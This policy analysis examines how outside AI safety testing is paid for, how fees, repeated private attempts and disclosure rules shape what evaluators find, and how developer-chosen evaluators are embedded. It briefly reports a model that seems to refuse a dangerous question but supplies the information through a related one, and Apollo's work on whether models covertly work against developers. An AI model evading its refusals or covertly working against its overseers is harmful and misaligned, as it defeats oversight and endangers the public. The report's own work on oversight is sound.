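The cut-off formula treats the cost of an outside test as fixed, but someone has to set the fee. In a voluntary scheme, a developer will pay no more than its gain from a certificate minus its gain from testing the system itself and publishing its own report. For example, a certificate might bring in $20 million of extra sales. The developer's own report would bring in $14 million, because customers partly believe it, and cost $1 million to produce. The developer would gain $13 million without the tester, so it will pay at most $7 million for the certificate.

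The ceiling is lower if the developer needs its private tests for other purposes, because it then spends the $1 million either way. In that case, the most it will pay an outsider is $6 million. Staff time, delay and the risk of leaks lower the ceiling further. On these figures, the developer with $10 billion in revenue would turn down even a free test that delayed a release by a week, because the delay alone would cost it more than the ceiling.

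The fee ceiling also depends on how much customers trust private reports. If the developer's own report earned only $8 million, the ceiling would be $13 million. Rules that make private reports more believable help customers but reduce what outside testers can charge.

### At-cost and monopoly fees

In the score model from the previous section, customers pay b million dollars for each point of safety they expect, and only developers with scores above t = 2F/b submit. If b = 0.25 and we ignore the developer's other costs, a fee of $5 million, equal to what the test costs the tester, gives a cut-off of 40, so 60% of developers submit.

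A profit-maximising tester would charge more than the test's $5 million cost. Each extra $1 million on the fee drives away 8% of all developers, so at a fee of F million dollars, the tester's average profit per developer in the market, in millions, is (F − 5)(1 − F/12.5). Profit is highest at a fee of $8.75 million, halfway between the test's cost and the $12.5 million at which nobody submits. The cut-off score is then 70, and 30% of developers submit. When scores are evenly spread, the profit-maximising fee always attracts half as many developers as a fee at cost. The developers it drives away score between 40 and 70, which raises the average score of silent developers from 20 to 35, so customers can conclude less from silence.

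Haupt, Immorlica and Lucier (2023), in *Certification Design for a Competitive Market*, reach a similar conclusion for a market where producers choose their products' quality and a certifier can sell many grades of certificate. Welfare is highest when the certifier sells every grade at cost. They also show that a new certifier never lowers welfare, whatever it charges, so a regulator can tolerate expensive testers as long as developers have an acceptable alternative. However, they assume that certifiers check quality honestly, but a new AI tester might compete by being lenient. Their measure of welfare also leaves out third parties, whose interests could justify a fee below cost if the public made up the difference.

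Charging "at cost" is hard because much of the cost is fixed, so the cost per developer depends on how many developers sign up. Suppose there are ten developers, each test costs $2 million to run, and the tester also spends $18 million a year on methods and secure facilities. A fee of $5 million attracts six developers on average, which covers the tester's total cost of $30 million. But a fee of $10 million attracts only two, and the tester's cost is then $11 million per developer. If it raises the fee to $11 million, about one developer remains, and that developer would have to pay $20 million, which is more than a certificate is worth to anyone. The tester goes out of business without ever having made a profit. If it had opened at $9 million and reset the fee to its average cost each year, the fee would have drifted down towards $5 million.

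### Why a monopoly tester may reveal little

A tester could make more money by selling a certificate that shows only that the developer bought it. If every developer buys one, customers assume that a certified system has the average score of 50, which is worth $12.5 million when b = 0.25, and that an uncertified system scores 0. Every developer whose system scores above 0 will therefore pay up to $12.5 million, and the tester doesn't have to run a proper test.

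This is close to the result in Lizzeri (1999). *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, but still captures a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The result assumes that sellers know their own quality, customers can see who took the test, and better information only moves money between sellers.

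AI developers do know their private results, but they can also publish them, which undermines the rest of the argument. At a fee of $12.5 million, a developer gains nothing from the certificate, so a safe developer would publish its own report instead if that earned even a little. Where the result does hold, it is worse for AI than for most products, because an empty certificate gives developers no reason to fix a dangerous system. When sellers can choose their quality, as in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier does lead them to raise it, but by less than if buyers had full information.

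*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) is closer to the AI case because the seller in its model knows some things about its product but not everything. A certifier can reveal what the seller already believes or run tests that discover something new. Celik and Strausz find that a monopolist certifier fully reveals the seller's beliefs but does too little of the testing that discovers something new.

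In the main example, the seller knows the chance that its product is good, and the certifier offers the same certificate, with no testing, at many prices. Buyers see which price the seller paid and infer how confident it is. Each price equals what that level of confidence is worth to buyers, so no seller gains by picking a different one. This raises the value of trade from 0.25 without a certifier to 0.33, where 1 is the value of a product known to be good. Fully testing every product would raise it to 0.5, but the certifier tests nothing because sellers with almost no chance of success would take the test only if it were free.

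When information about quality is more valuable, the certifier does run some tests, but it gives full tests to sellers who are confident in their product and vaguer ones to sellers who are doubtful. A better test for doubtful sellers would tempt confident ones to pose as doubtful, and the certifier would have to charge everyone less to prevent that. This is a problem for AI safety, because developers who doubt their systems are safe most need thorough tests. Celik and Strausz suggest minimum standards for tests, but warn that these could drive weaker sellers away.

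Nobody is likely to sell AI certificates through a menu of prices like this one. Still, the model gives a reason to expect that testers who depend on developers' fees will be better at confirming what developers believe than at finding problems the developers have missed.

### Separate fees for testing and publishing

A tester can charge one fee to run the test and another to let the developer publish the result. Haghpanah and colleagues show how the tester can use the second fee to trap a developer that would rather not take part.

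The system in the earlier example is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, so customers who expect no testing pay $50 million for it. The tester now offers an accurate test for free and charges just under $50 million to publish the result. If customers still expected no testing, the developer would take the test, because it could publish a good result and keep slightly more than $50 million after the fee, or hide a bad result and still get $50 million. Customers foresee this and pay nothing for a system with no published result, which forces a developer with a good result to pay the fee. On average the developer and the tester each end up with about $25 million, whereas the developer would have made $50 million if the tester did not exist. Declining the test would not help the developer, because it cannot prove that it declined.

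The tester can earn even more with a less accurate test. The most profitable test gives just over a quarter of unsafe systems a score of at least 50, high enough to be worth publishing, and raises the tester's average income to about $32 million. Haghpanah and colleagues looked for the fees that guarantee the tester the most income even if customers' expectations are unfavorable to it. The publishing fee is always positive. The testing fee is zero in this example, but positive when the possible values are evenly spread over a range.

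This trap is weaker for a developer that already has private test results. A developer with bad results has little hope of doing better on a second test, and one with good results wants a certificate anyway. The model fits best when a danger is new and developers have not yet tested for it. The trap could also disappear if customers could see who had taken the test, since they would have no reason to distrust a developer that refused before knowing anything about its system's safety.

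With the accurate test, a publishing fee keeps every unsafe system's result hidden from third parties. A scheme meant to protect the public should charge for the test and publish every result at no extra charge, even though developers with bad private results would then be less likely to take part.

### Pass marks and coarse grades

How much detail a tester reports also affects who will pay. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who do not know their own quality, secretly choose a test and publish the result only if they like it. Tests sometimes produce no result, so a seller who publishes nothing may not be hiding a bad one.

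In equilibrium, sellers choose the test that makes customers think worst of a seller who discloses no result. If customers expected a different test, a seller could secretly switch to this one and, when it stayed silent, still receive the higher price based on the test customers expected. Detail above the pass mark does not change how customers interpret silence, so a pass/fail test serves sellers just as well, and they will prefer it if it is cheaper or more reliable.

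Sellers also prefer a lower pass mark than a planner would choose if the goal were to match prices to quality as closely as possible. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, where a quarter of developers have no result, sellers choose 33 and the planner would choose 58. With a mark of 33, the systems that pass average 67 and the rest average 33, so passing a system that scores 40 misleads customers more than failing it would.

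When tests are costly, raising the pass mark slightly leads fewer sellers to take them, which DeMarzo and colleagues count as a saving. A monopoly tester's fee reduces testing much further, cutting the share of sellers who take the test from 47% to 30% in their numerical example. If a regulator raises the pass mark, the monopolist can respond by raising its fee, which may cancel some of the benefit.

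A planner worried about third-party harm would see the fall in testing as a loss, since the untested systems may be dangerous. The planner would also set the pass mark for each danger by how much risk the public should bear, which has little to do with matching prices to quality. One extension that does apply to AI is that sellers with good private information may choose harder tests to set themselves apart. Customers could therefore learn something when a developer buys a level 1 audit even though level 2 is available.

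Less detailed grades can also bring in weaker developers. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024) finds that a profit-maximising certifier sells a precise test at a fee so high that only some sellers buy it. A regulator who wanted to give the market as much information as possible would choose a coarser test that more sellers take. Asseyer and Weksler suggest combining the low scores into one grade and reporting the higher ones exactly.

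The score model shows why this might help. At a $5 million fee, exact certificates keep out every developer scoring below 40. If the tester instead gives all of these developers the grade "below 40" and they all submit, customers assume an average score of 20, which is worth exactly the fee. Participation can then rise from 60% to 100%. Customers learn nothing new, because they already knew that the silent developers scored below 40, but the tester has now examined the most dangerous systems and can tell their developers what is wrong. This works only if customers expect every developer to hold a certificate. If they don't, the developers below 40 can all stay silent.

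Asseyer and Weksler note that 96% of the US dishwasher market carries the simple Energy Star label, while only about half of US municipal bonds have a detailed credit rating. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two markets differ in many other ways. Pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018). An AI tester could also keep exact scores from the public while giving them to a regulator.

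### Charging customers instead

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares seller-paid and buyer-paid certification. Buyers learn from both the presence and the absence of a certificate when sellers pay, but only from the tests they order when they pay themselves.

To illustrate the model, suppose a safe system is worth $100 million to a buyer and an unsafe one $20 million. One developer in four has a safe system, which costs $55 million to build, while unsafe systems cost nothing. If developers pay for testing, the tester charges $45 million, every developer with a safe system buys a certificate, and the buyer correctly concludes that the others are unsafe.

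If the buyer pays, the tester charges $20 million. Safe developers ask $60 million for their systems, and a third of unsafe developers bluff by asking the same price. A system offered at $60 million is then equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the buyer orders a test two-thirds of the time. One system in twelve is unsafe but sells for $60 million without a test. The tester chooses a fee that keeps the odds even because buyers value a test most when they are most uncertain. Before testing costs, it still earns only about $6.7 million per system on average, compared with $11.25 million when developers pay.

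This is a good argument for charging developers, but it assumes an honest tester. Stahl and Strausz call capture a primary concern but leave it out of their analysis, partly because an unsafe seller would want to bribe the tester no matter who paid for the test. They also find that charging buyers may be better for welfare if a subsidy brings the price below cost.

Neither arrangement does much for people who aren't customers, because customers want tests for the dangers they face, whoever pays. Buyer-paid testing is even harder to arrange when there are many customers, since each can wait for another to pay.

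Testers hired by customers can avoid relying on the developer for access. According to Stahl and Strausz, the state-subsidised product tester Stiftung Warentest used to order samples from manufacturers, but began buying from shops after it found that the manufacturers were manipulating the samples. An AI tester can similarly use an ordinary customer account, but only after release, and it could not examine the model without its safeguards or read its raw reasoning.

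### Comparing fee structures

The same average fee can have very different effects depending on when developers pay and what they pay for. The table applies four fee structures to the score model, again with b = 0.25 and a total testing cost of $5 million per model.

| Fee | Participation | Threat to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: $5 million in advance, whatever the result | 60% | The tester gains nothing from a better score, but may want repeat business |
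| Per test: $3 million for data leaks, $2 million for pathogens | 76% for leaks, 0% for pathogens | The tester profits from recommending unnecessary tests if the fee exceeds its cost |
| Success-contingent: $100,000 per point scored | 100% | The tester earns $1 million by adding ten points |
| Subscription: $30 million for six models | 0% if developers cannot predict their scores | The tester could lose a year's income by upsetting one client |

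The per-test row is for a market where customers care only about leaks. When the tests are sold separately, more developers buy the leak test than would buy the full package, but none buy the pathogen test. Selling the two together for a flat $5 million reduces leak testing to 60% and raises pathogen testing from zero to 60%. Packages can therefore get developers to pay for tests that mainly protect third parties.

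Success-contingent fees attract every developer because those with low scores pay little. At $100,000 a point, the average fee is $5 million, which covers the tester's costs, and each developer keeps $150,000 for every point it can prove. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that a seller who does not know its quality cares only about the expected fee, so the advantage of success-contingent fees depends on developers having private results. The fee also takes 40% of a developer's reward for making its system safer.

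A simpler version charges only developers that pass. Developers with poor private results then lose little by taking the test, but the tester earns nothing when it correctly fails a system. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, credit rating agencies commonly charged more for better ratings, and regulators blamed this for inflated ratings. The reform associated with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, called for fixed upfront fees that an agency would receive even if the client hired another agency to issue the rating.

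*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that flat fees can make certificates less informative. In its model, a certifier makes the same profit with flat and success-contingent fees, because it can adjust what it reveals. With flat fees, it gives strong and weak sellers the same certificate often enough that all of them will pay the same fee. Trade in the model is just as efficient, but vaguer certificates for AI systems could harm third parties. A regulator that requires flat fees should therefore also specify what the tester must report.

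Subscriptions prevent a developer from submitting only its safest models, provided it signs up before it knows how they will score. This condition also makes subscriptions hard to sell, because customers learn nothing from a refusal by a developer that doesn't know its scores, and the developer expects to earn $75 million from six models whether or not it buys the $30 million subscription. The developers most likely to subscribe are those confident that they are safer than their rivals and those whose large customers insist on it. Long contracts that a developer cannot cancel would make the tester less afraid of upsetting it.

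Low fees can make testers less honest. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) cites a result by Roland Strausz that a certifier may need to charge more than the monopoly price to remain credible, since it resists bribes only if it has enough future profit to lose. In the score model, a tester that charges $8.75 million makes a profit of $3.75 million on each test. One that charges $5 million makes no profit, so it would lose none if developers stopped using it. A scheme that holds fees down to cost therefore needs some other penalty for dishonest testers, such as the loss of a licence.

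## Making rules for the tests that developers run in private

A developer that can repeat a noisy test in private will probably get a good result to publish eventually. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

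Suppose also that a safe system passes 90% of the time and that half of all systems are safe. If every developer gets one attempt, 82% of the systems that pass are safe. If every developer makes ten private attempts and publishes only the best result, nearly all systems pass and only 53% of those are safe, so customers learn almost nothing from a pass.

The damage comes from hiding the failures. Customers who saw all ten results would learn far more than they would from a single test, because a safe system would pass about nine of the ten tests and an unsafe one about two.

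In practice, test attempts are rarely statistically independent. A system that fails because it lacks a safeguard will probably fail again, so running one test ten times gives the developer fewer than ten independent chances to pass. But the developer can also change the system slightly between attempts or try a different test, and each change adds another chance to pass by luck.

### Meta's private tests on Chatbot Arena

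The best evidence on repeated private attempts comes from a leaderboard that measures popularity, not safety. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users anonymous answers from two models, asks which is better and turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model there and publish a score only for the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

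To see how much this could help, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, but a developer still gains by publishing the higher of two noisy scores.

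The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation puts it at about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten. Arena says it is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how much the variants differ. The best of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so Arena's figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which voting noise alone could produce. The 50-point figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, which would require voters to actually prefer some variants to others. Arena argues that choosing a variant because voters prefer it is good, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

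This defence works only if customers get the variant that voters liked. Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard to appeal to human voters, and Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. A developer could do the same with a safety test by submitting a variant that refuses far more requests than the one it sells.

Private attempts can also teach a developer what the test contains. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Arena objects that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to its own leaderboard.

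Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that this business reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. When the company, then called LMArena, launched the service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method.

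Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to cap private variants, for example at three per developer at a time. Arena has done neither. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can test multiple variants with no stated limit except the system's capacity, and Arena sends them the results privately. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule.

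Arena also now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. New votes remove the benefit of luck, because a variant that scored well by chance will fall back to its true level, but they don't remove the benefit of tuning a model to please voters.

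### A simulated market for repeated attempts

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how paid retries affect an AI market, which nobody has tested in a real experiment. The simulated market contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, the media and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 rounds, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers choose a developer. Language models make the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders in one version, and fixed rules make them in the other.

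In one condition, the evaluator becomes a company that sells attempts at its benchmarks. Each attempt costs 0.05 units of a developer's research budget, and the leaderboard shows the best result. Developers run by language models can buy up to ten attempts a round. Those that pay also learn early how new benchmarks weight different skills. Four of the six developers get an allowance from a parent company to spend on attempts.

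In the language-model version, selling attempts widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction. The average share of budgets spent on safety fell by 1.1 percentage points. A developer called Apex gained 8.1 points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by 2.2 points. Dave and colleagues attribute Apex's gain to its being well placed to use the extra attempts, although two rivals had allowances more than six times as large. Market concentration fell slightly in this version but rose slightly in the one with fixed rules.

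These results are weak evidence. The language-model figures come from only two pairs of runs. The fixed-rule version had 30 runs, but its rise in concentration could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20). The condition also changes several things at once, so it is impossible to tell whether the retries, the early information or the allowances caused the effects. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction of any real market. One hypothesis worth testing is that selling retries shifts customers towards developers that are good at using them, whether or not those developers are safe.

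### Why a duty to disclose can stop testing

Requiring developers to disclose every test result, so that they can't hide failures, can discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a seller that tests its product and discloses the result if disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test at all if disclosure is mandatory.

In the earlier example, a system is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing. Suppose the test costs $1 million instead of $30 million, and disclosure is voluntary. If customers expected no testing, the developer could test in secret and hide a bad result, earning $74 million on average after the cost of the test. It would earn only $50 million without testing, so it would test. Customers foresee this and pay nothing when they see no result. The developer then earns $49 million on average and keeps testing, because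 it would earn nothing if it stopped.

Suppose the law requires disclosure and everyone obeys it. Customers can then infer that a developer with no published result hasn't tested, so they pay it $50 million. If the developer tested, it would receive either $100 million or nothing, which also averages $50 million, but the test would cost $1 million. The developer therefore skips the test, and nobody finds out whether the system is safe.

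In this example, skipping the test is no loss to society, because the test only changes who pays what. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information and that mandatory disclosure is better for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies this result. If sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate, as AI developers usually do, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better.

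Testing is much more valuable if the developer can fix the problems it finds. Suppose a $20 million repair would make the unsafe system worth $100 million. A developer that tests then earns an average of $89 million after all costs, so it tests even if it must disclose everything. The paradox should therefore be most serious for dangers that are expensive to fix, or that customers won't pay to have fixed.

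In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study firms that face different testing costs. Voluntary disclosure encourages testing because a firm can hide a bad result, and because a firm that doesn't test suffers when customers suspect it of hiding one. Mandatory disclosure removes both incentives, but customers learn everything the firms know. They show that either rule can be better for society. If demand is linear, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains only half of what society gains from a test, so it would refuse to spend $6 million on a test worth $10 million to society.

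In the model, the harm falls on customers. If it fell only on outsiders, customers would ignore test results, and neither rule would give a firm much reason to test.

Enforcing a disclosure duty more strictly can also reduce testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a regulator that sometimes catches firms hiding results and fines them. More inspections make hiding results riskier. But they also make the public trust a firm that reports no results more when inspectors find nothing, so not testing becomes more attractive. Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may leave some results hidden, even if extra inspections are free.

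### Liability for known dangers

Even without a duty to disclose results, the law can discourage testing if it holds developers liable only for dangers they knew about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that will cause outsiders $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million, and repairing the flaw costs $30 million. Testing would save outsiders $10 million on average, but a developer that tests expects to pay $4 million ($1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of a $30 million repair), while one that never tests pays nothing.

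Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was, reverses the choice. The untested system now costs its developer $10 million in expected damages, so spending $4 million to test and repair is worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandating disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because customers who know they will receive compensation don't need to know the risk.

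But strict liability works only if the developer can pay, and after a catastrophe it may not be able to. If it would go bankrupt after paying $35 million, its expected loss without a test falls to $3.5 million, and it again chooses not to test.

### Requiring the test as well as the disclosure

A duty to test removes the paradox, since a developer can no longer avoid disclosure by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. They doubt that it can, because regulators don't know what each test costs a firm or what it might reveal.

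Existing testing rules for ordinary products are narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is toxic. A list of required AI tests would probably go out of date much faster.

A regulator could limit this problem by requiring and publishing a short list of tests for well-understood dangers, while letting developers keep the results of exploratory tests confidential. Developers would then have less reason to avoid looking for new problems. But they could still hide what they found, so the regulator might want to see serious findings in private.

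### Registering tests in advance

Registration means recording a test's details before running it, including which system it will examine and what counts as a pass. If the developer never publishes the result, outsiders know that it is missing.

Clinical trials are the main precedent. In 2004 Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial showed the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers. After several such scandals, a 2007 US law required many trial sponsors to post their results on a public registry, generally within a year of finishing a trial.

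Compliance has been mediocre. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, writing in *The Lancet* in 2020, examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under the US rules. They found that 41% had reported within the one-year deadline and 64% had reported by the time of the study. Dahm and colleagues note that the law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, but that regulators rarely imposed them. A full year of fines at that rate would come to $3.65 million, which is less than the developer with $10 billion in revenue in the earlier examples would lose by delaying a model for a week.

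AI tests would be harder to police than clinical trials. A company can hardly run a trial in secret, because trials need patients, doctors and approval from an outside body, but a developer can test a model overnight on its own computers. A registry would therefore work best for tests run by outsiders, who can count every attempt. Arena, for instance, knows how many variants each developer has tried and could publish that number next to the score.

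*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical safeguards for outside tests. Models would run in a sealed environment that logs and signs every input and output. Test writers would publish a hash of the questions and answers in advance, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. This would prove that nobody had rewritten the test afterwards. If developers used hashes to register their own test plans, the registry would also have to show how many plans each developer had filed. Otherwise, a developer could file ten and reveal only the one that worked.

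A registry of every test would bring back the disclosure paradox, because customers could see that a developer had not tested and would stop suspecting it of hiding results. In the example with the $1 million test, the developer would skip the test and collect $50 million.

One way around this is to require registration only for tests that a developer wants to cite in public. Developers could still test in secret first, so customers would still be suspicious of one with no registered test. But a lucky pass in private wouldn't be enough, because the developer would have to pass again in a test it had already registered.

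### Capping attempts or testing again

The table compares rules for the noisy test at the start of this section, where unsafe systems pass 20% of the time, safe ones pass 90% of the time, and half of all systems are safe.

| Rule | Unsafe systems that pass | Passing systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 82% |
| Best of three attempts | 49% | 67% |
| Best of ten attempts | 89% | 53% |
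| Best of ten, then one fresh test that counts | 18% | 83% |
| Ten published attempts, with at least six passes | 0.6% | 99% |

A cap of three attempts helps, but it still lets through almost half of the unsafe systems. The cap that Singh and colleagues suggest is looser, because it limits how many variants a developer can test at the same time, not in total. However, developers find and fix problems by testing repeatedly, so a strict cap might lead a developer with one attempt left to release a repaired system without checking the repair.

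A fresh test lets developers keep testing in private but removes almost all the benefit of luck. The tester should use new questions, so that developers can't train for them, and should check that the system is the one customers will get. Developers must also be unable to withdraw once the test has begun, or they could retake it until they passed. Arena already has this rule for publicly released models.

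Publishing all ten attempts gives by far the best information, but it costs ten times as much, so it is practical only when each run is cheap. The benefit also depends on the errors in each run being independent. If a test misses a danger because of how it was designed, every repeat will miss it too.

### Protecting developers that look for problems

Legal protection for good-faith testing would reduce what a developer risks by learning about a flaw. For example, a law could keep test records out of court, so that a developer needn't fear having to hand them over, as Capital One had to do with its consultant's report. But victims might need those records to prove their case.

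Complete immunity for known flaws wouldn't by itself persuade the developer in the liability example to test, because testing would cost it $1 million and not testing would cost nothing. If it did test, it would have no reason to spend $30 million on a repair. The protection should therefore apply only to developers that report what they find to a regulator and fix it promptly.

Developers also need a reason to test. A law could make them liable for any danger that a standard test would have revealed, whether or not they ran the test. The developer that didn't test would then face $10 million in expected damages, so testing and repairing for $4 million would again be cheaper, provided that it could afford to pay the damages. The law could also protect developers from liability for flaws that the standard tests missed, if they ran those tests and fixed the problems they found. Developers would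 then have a strong interest in keeping the list of standard tests short.

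## Deciding whether the developer may hire and pay its own tester

Under a developer-pays arrangement, the developer chooses its tester and pays it directly. This is the simplest way to get outside testing started, but it gives the tester a reason to keep the developer happy.

### The case for developer-pays

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to do this work through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. A legislature or an industry fund would almost certainly have taken longer to arrange this.

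Anthropic and Accenture also expect to invest large sums, at least $1 billion each over five years, or $200 million a year. Philanthropic funding has been much smaller. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. Anthropic's yearly share would cover about 90 such grants. However, the two companies say the money is for building capacity, so only part of it may go to testing Anthropic's models.

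Having the developer pay also puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, without a new tax or levy. And a developer may open its systems more readily to a tester it has chosen and bound by contract.

Neither speed nor access strictly requires the developer to pay the tester. Reuters reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, hardware and internal access at Anthropic, and METR takes no money from AI companies. Scale is the stronger argument for having developers pay, since METR probably couldn't afford to do the same at every developer.

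### How the fee can soften a finding

A tester that depends on repeat business has a reason not to upset its client. In the earlier example, a developer that releases six models a year pays its tester $1.8 million to $3.6 million annually. For a small tester, one such client could be worth as much as Apollo's grant. The tester can protect that income without lying, by ending its search a little early or calling a worrying result inconclusive.

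Other business between the developer and its tester makes this worse. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie cite the case as a warning for AI. They add that a tester's staff may own shares in a developer where they used to work, or may hope for a job with a developer later.

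A developer that chooses its own tester can get a more favorable result even if every tester is honest. Suppose a system deserves 50 points out of 100, the pass mark is 60, and the scores ten testers would give it have a standard deviation of 10 points because some are stricter than others. A tester picked at random would pass the system about 16% of the time. A developer that knows from earlier reports how strict each tester is can hire the most lenient of the ten, who would pass it about 82% of the time.

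Developers' control over publication is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes company contracts that require testers to get written approval before publishing their research and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy and that no payment depends on the results. It offers every tester money or free use of its models, and some decline. But a tester that declines the money is still subject to review, as METR was when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

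Testers that developers pay do sometimes publish criticism. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5, and SecureBio reported that the model would appear to refuse a dangerous question but then give the information by answering a closely related one. At the time, another part of SecureBio was waiting for a decision on a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation. This example doesn't show how often paid testers hold back. A tester that becomes slightly more lenient each year may not notice the change.

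### Who decides what in the 2026 agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI have reached agreements that divide up payment, selection, access and publication differently.

| Tester and developer | Payer | Selector | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's so far | More limited than METR's so far |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
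| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Agreed models, data and periods; approved staff only | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI | One large training run, within agreed limits | Public reporting expected |
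| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Public reporting expected |

The developer chose the tester in all six cases, which experts who spoke to Reuters considered a threat to independence.

Accenture has ties to Anthropic besides the fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it could lose sales if its findings put clients off Claude. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times, they asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture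 would probably not meet the first condition, but an ordinary fee would satisfy the second.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic favours pooled or government funding and, until that exists, will try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. Accenture also plans to work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic.

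METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the six, even though METR receives no fee. Anthropic withholds only customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the top one. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, where testers do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. Access can work much like a fee, because a tester that wants a higher tier has a reason to please the developer.

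OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. They fall well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

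Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

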